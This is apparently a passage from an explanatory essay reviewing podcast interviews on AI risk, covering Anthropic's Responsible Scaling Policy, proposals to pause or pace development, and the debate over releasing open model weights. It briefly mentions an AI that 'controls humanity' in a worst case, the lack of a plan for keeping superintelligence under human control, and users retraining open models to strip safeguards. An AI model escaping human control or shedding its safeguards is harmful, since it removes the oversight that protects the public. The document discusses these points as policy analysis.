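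There is also good evidence that Anthropic sped up the race. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company shortly before the episode, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion shortly after. The episode's chapter on Amazon's investment lasts 15 seconds. By September 2026, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, which gave both Anthropic and its competitors a strong incentive to move faster. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei counted AI companies among the dangers.

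The argument also assumes that being careful makes a large difference. Hubinger said in 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. If that is right, the difference in risk between a careful developer and a careless one may be much smaller than the 15 points in the example, at least for the most powerful systems. The argument is more convincing for misuse, because a careful company can refuse dangerous requests and guard its models against theft, though it can do little about a rival that doesn't.

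### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main attempt to turn caution into rules was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published commitment to strengthen safeguards as its models became capable of more dangerous things. The company released the policy on 19 September 2023, and Bartlett spent seven minutes of the interview on it. Anthropic based the policy's levels on the biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed its models of the time at level two. Level three was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached level three before the matching safeguards were ready.

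The levels delayed at least one release. Amodei's staff feared that a new model had reached level three, spent almost a week testing it and decided that it hadn't. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. Anthropic deserves credit for waiting, but if a delay of a few days was that painful, a promise to pause for several months would have been much harder to keep.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level-three safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that stopping on its own while competitors continued would help nobody. The revised policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Dropping the promise is a serious retreat, because it was what would have forced Anthropic to act against its commercial interest.

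### Pausing, from 2023 to 2026

The interview includes a two-minute chapter titled "Should we pause AI progress?" Thousands of people had signed an open letter that March asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it might become necessary to halt AI progress if evidence showed that alignment was extremely hard. A commenter on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* contrasted Anthropic's statement with Amodei's later statements that he didn't advocate a pause and didn't think one was possible.

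The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic had written about what to do if the evidence turned out badly. But it never said clearly what evidence would be bad enough. The original Responsible Scaling Policy came closest, by using the company's own safeguards as the test.

By late 2026, Amodei wanted governments to play a larger part in slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

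The delay went further than anything the 2023 policy had visibly forced Anthropic to do, but its direct effect is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate supports Amodei's view that one company can't slow the field much by waiting, and it makes his case for a law stronger than his case for relying on careful developers.

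## Other founders on open models and competition

If AI is dangerous, someone has to decide who can use it. Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private and sells access to the models. Emad Mostaque, whom Bartlett interviewed nine months before Amodei, helped give a model away. He ran Stability AI, which paid for much of the work behind Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from written descriptions. The show dates his episode to 6 January 2023, but the two men talked in December, shortly before the football World Cup final.

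### Emad Mostaque's case for giving models away

Mostaque had managed a hedge fund and then used older kinds of AI to look for treatments for his son's autism. According to the transcript of his episode, from the show's last weeks as Cartoon Avatars, he came to see AI as infrastructure as important as the internet. He doubted it would ever reach India or Africa, because the few organisations able to build it, mostly big technology companies and OpenAI, weren't going to release it. He accepted that powerful technology is also dangerous, but thought it "colonialist" to withhold it from people because they supposedly didn't know better. He objected that "nobody elected" the technology companies making that choice.

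Mostaque also argued that releasing a model brings more people into the debate about it. Millions of developers were already working with Stable Diffusion, and governments and film studios had begun to discuss it. He compared the dispute to the one over cryptography decades earlier, when people wanted to restrict the technology because criminals could use it, even though it also protects everyone else. If nobody released models openly, he said, AI would belong to large companies that make most of their money from advertising. He wondered what would happen when a chat assistant with a realistic human voice started whispering to people to buy things.

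Bartlett objected that some people wanted such systems held back until society understood them better. Mostaque replied that users of 4chan, a notoriously unruly message board, had had the model for months and "nothing bad has really come of it". Bartlett then moved on to the state of the industry. He should have asked a follow-up question, because the model had been public for less than four months and neither man could know what strangers were doing with copies on their own computers. Even if an image generator had caused no harm, that would be weak evidence about the safety of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

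Mostaque told Bartlett "I think it should all be regulated", though he didn't know how. But a law passed after a model's release can bind the companies that build on the model but can't delete the copies. Four months later he gave a much darker view of where AI might lead. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario*, quotes him as saying that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity", and that he hoped it would find people a bit boring. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs some limit on what to release. Mostaque came closest to offering one in his answer to Bartlett, when he contrasted his company's "tiny models" with very large language models.

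### Whether openness pays

Mostaque also thought openness was the better business model. Much of the internet's basic software, including many databases, is open source, so anyone can read, use and change the code. Companies earn money from it by adapting it for customers and running it for them at scale. He expected the same to happen with AI.

Mostaque's own best example shows a weakness in his plan. Lensa, an app that turned selfies into artistic portraits, ran on Stable Diffusion, and he believed it was making $5 million a day. That money went to Lensa's owner, which hadn't paid to train the model.

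Bartlett's guests from older open-source companies knew the problem well. In October 2023 he interviewed the head of the database company MongoDB, and the episode's listing in Cartoon Avatars includes a nine-minute chapter on the company's paid cloud service and "the license change". MongoDB had tightened its licence in 2018 so that other companies couldn't simply sell its database as their own service. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, discussed open-source AI, among other things, on the show in February 2025. The show's notes mention his controversy at the time with WP Engine, a WordPress hosting company he accused of giving too little back.

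AI probably makes the problem worse. Volunteers can write a lot of software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the computers that train a leading model. Stability AI was short of money by the time Mostaque resigned in March 2024.

Redpoint had invested in Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data and competes with Databricks. Both companies released open language models in 2024, and Bartlett interviewed the heads of both. The interview with Snowflake's Sridhar Ramaswamy is listed at 51 minutes in Redpoint's episode list and the one with Databricks' Ali Ghodsi at 74, so the investment didn't keep Snowflake's rival off the show or shorten his interview.

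### Rivals, governments and a seat at the table

Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data that other companies use to train their models. Bartlett released his interview with Wang on 3 November 2023, the day after the British government's AI safety summit ended. The chapter "What role does government play in regulating AI?" takes up about a fifth of the episode, and shorter chapters cover the atomic bomb, reliance on Taiwan and the summit. Scale AI isn't among the investments Redpoint names in its notes.

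Another of Wang's chapters is titled "Competing curves of scale and democratization in AI", which is a fair description of why the argument over open models never settles. The cost of training the best model has tended to rise, which concentrates power in a few companies. Meanwhile, the cost of matching last year's best model falls, which spreads the same abilities to many more people. Both trends are real, but people who worry about monopoly look at the first and people who worry about terrorists look at the second.

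Bartlett interviewed Sam Altman in May 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o. Unsupervised Learning also carried the interview, as *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) Talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI*, with a discussion by two of the programme's regulars at the end. The Logan Bartlett Show's *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024) has a chapter on open source and making money that lasts a little over six minutes. The chapters on regulation and safety together last less than four minutes, and the one on fast takeoff lasts less than two.

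Mostaque told Bartlett it was ironic that OpenAI had begun with a promise of openness and then kept its leading models closed. Altman later moved closer to Mostaque's view. In January 2025 he said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August the company released two open models. The change was smaller than his remark suggested, because OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

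Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had backed both companies in the AI race and people warning about it. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023. Bartlett interviewed him in July 2023, and about an hour of the 84-minute episode is about AI and its dangers. It is one of four episodes mainly about AI risk, along with the Hanson, Yudkowsky and Amodei interviews.

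One chapter of Tallinn's interview is called "Having a seat at the table by investing in artificial intelligence", and a later one covers DeepMind's sale to Google and its ethics board. The idea of investing to get a seat at the table resembles Amodei's argument for Anthropic, that a careful person does more good inside the industry than outside it. But an investor with a small stake has much less control than a chief executive. He can ask awkward questions, but he usually can't stop a training run or the sale of the company. His money also helps the company move faster, even if no one listens to him.

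Founders in other businesses also discussed the dangers of AI. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video-streaming company Twitch, spent nearly 19 minutes on a chapter called "AI Concerns" in June 2023. Five months later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and put Shear in charge for a few days.

### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and switch the model off if it discovers something alarming. None of this works once people have downloaded the model's parameters. A user can retrain an open model to drop its safeguards, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and pass on the altered version. Mostaque told Bartlett that Stable Diffusion's developers had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a 1.6-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick.

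Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was one of the best-known critics of open releases in 2023, but he made his case elsewhere. Logan Bartlett's listings from the months around the publication of Suleyman's book that year don't include him. The Bartlett who interviewed him was Steven, the host of *The Diary of a CEO*. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), he said he did not object to the open models of the day. He feared that if developers kept releasing every new generation, small groups or even individuals would gain powers that only states have had. One critic had compared trying to prevent this to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, and Suleyman conceded that the critic had a point.

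A reader of that interview correctly objected that paid access to a closed model also spreads its power. People also regularly find ways around the safeguards on closed models. But the developer can fix those safeguards after someone gets around them, so keeping a model closed reduces misuse but doesn't eliminate it.

Bartlett also asked Amodei about open models. The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* has a chapter of just over four minutes called "Dario's opinion on open-source models". The chapter list doesn't give his answer, but he later called open source a "red herring" in Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He said that when a competitor releases a model, he cares whether it is good, not whether it is open. He argued that large models need expensive computers to run, so most customers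 will pay somebody to host them either way. He added that people can't see how a model works just by looking at its parameters, as they can by reading a program's source code.

This is mostly right as a point about competition, though an open model also lets many companies compete to host it, which should push prices down. It doesn't settle the question of safety. The cost of hosting will stop a teenager from running the largest models but not a government or a well-funded criminal group, and that cost tends to fall. Mostaque said that the time Stable Diffusion took to make an image on the best graphics card had dropped from 5.6 seconds to 0.9 in under four months. Amodei's remark about source code only somewhat weakens the claim that openness brings scrutiny, because outside researchers need a model's parameters to study what happens inside it, and most of them can get those only from open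 models.

In a statement to Fortune that summer, the chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying against open source in a way that would "stifle innovation, make AI less safe and secure, and less democratic". Anthropic told the magazine that he had called for a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic, and it restated its support for export controls. A transparency standard would be much less restrictive than a ban on open models. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or runs a model and loses sales when governments restrict exports, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones.

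Mostaque's comparison with cryptography is the best argument for openness, but its strength depends on the kind of harm. Publishing a good encryption method helps defenders more than attackers, because experts can find its flaws and it still protects messages when attackers know how it works. Something similar may be true of software security, since a model that helps an attacker find a flaw can also help the software's owner find and fix it. This is much less likely to be true of engineered diseases, because one person might release a germ in an afternoon, while a vaccine would take months to make and longer to distribute. A sensible policy could therefore support most open releases but oppose releasing models that give real help with biological weapons.

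In late 2026 the best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. A US law against open releases wouldn't bind those companies, so Suleyman's critic has a stronger case than he had in 2023. The short gap also limits what a careful company can achieve by keeping its models closed. If open models are only months behind in biology too, then well before the end of 2026 people could download a model about as capable as Claude Opus 4, without the extra protections Anthropic gave it in May 2025. The delay is still useful if somebody takes advantage of it. Laboratories that make DNA to order, for instance, could spend those months improving how they screen customers' requests, which would also help block the route to disaster in Yudkowsky's protein example.
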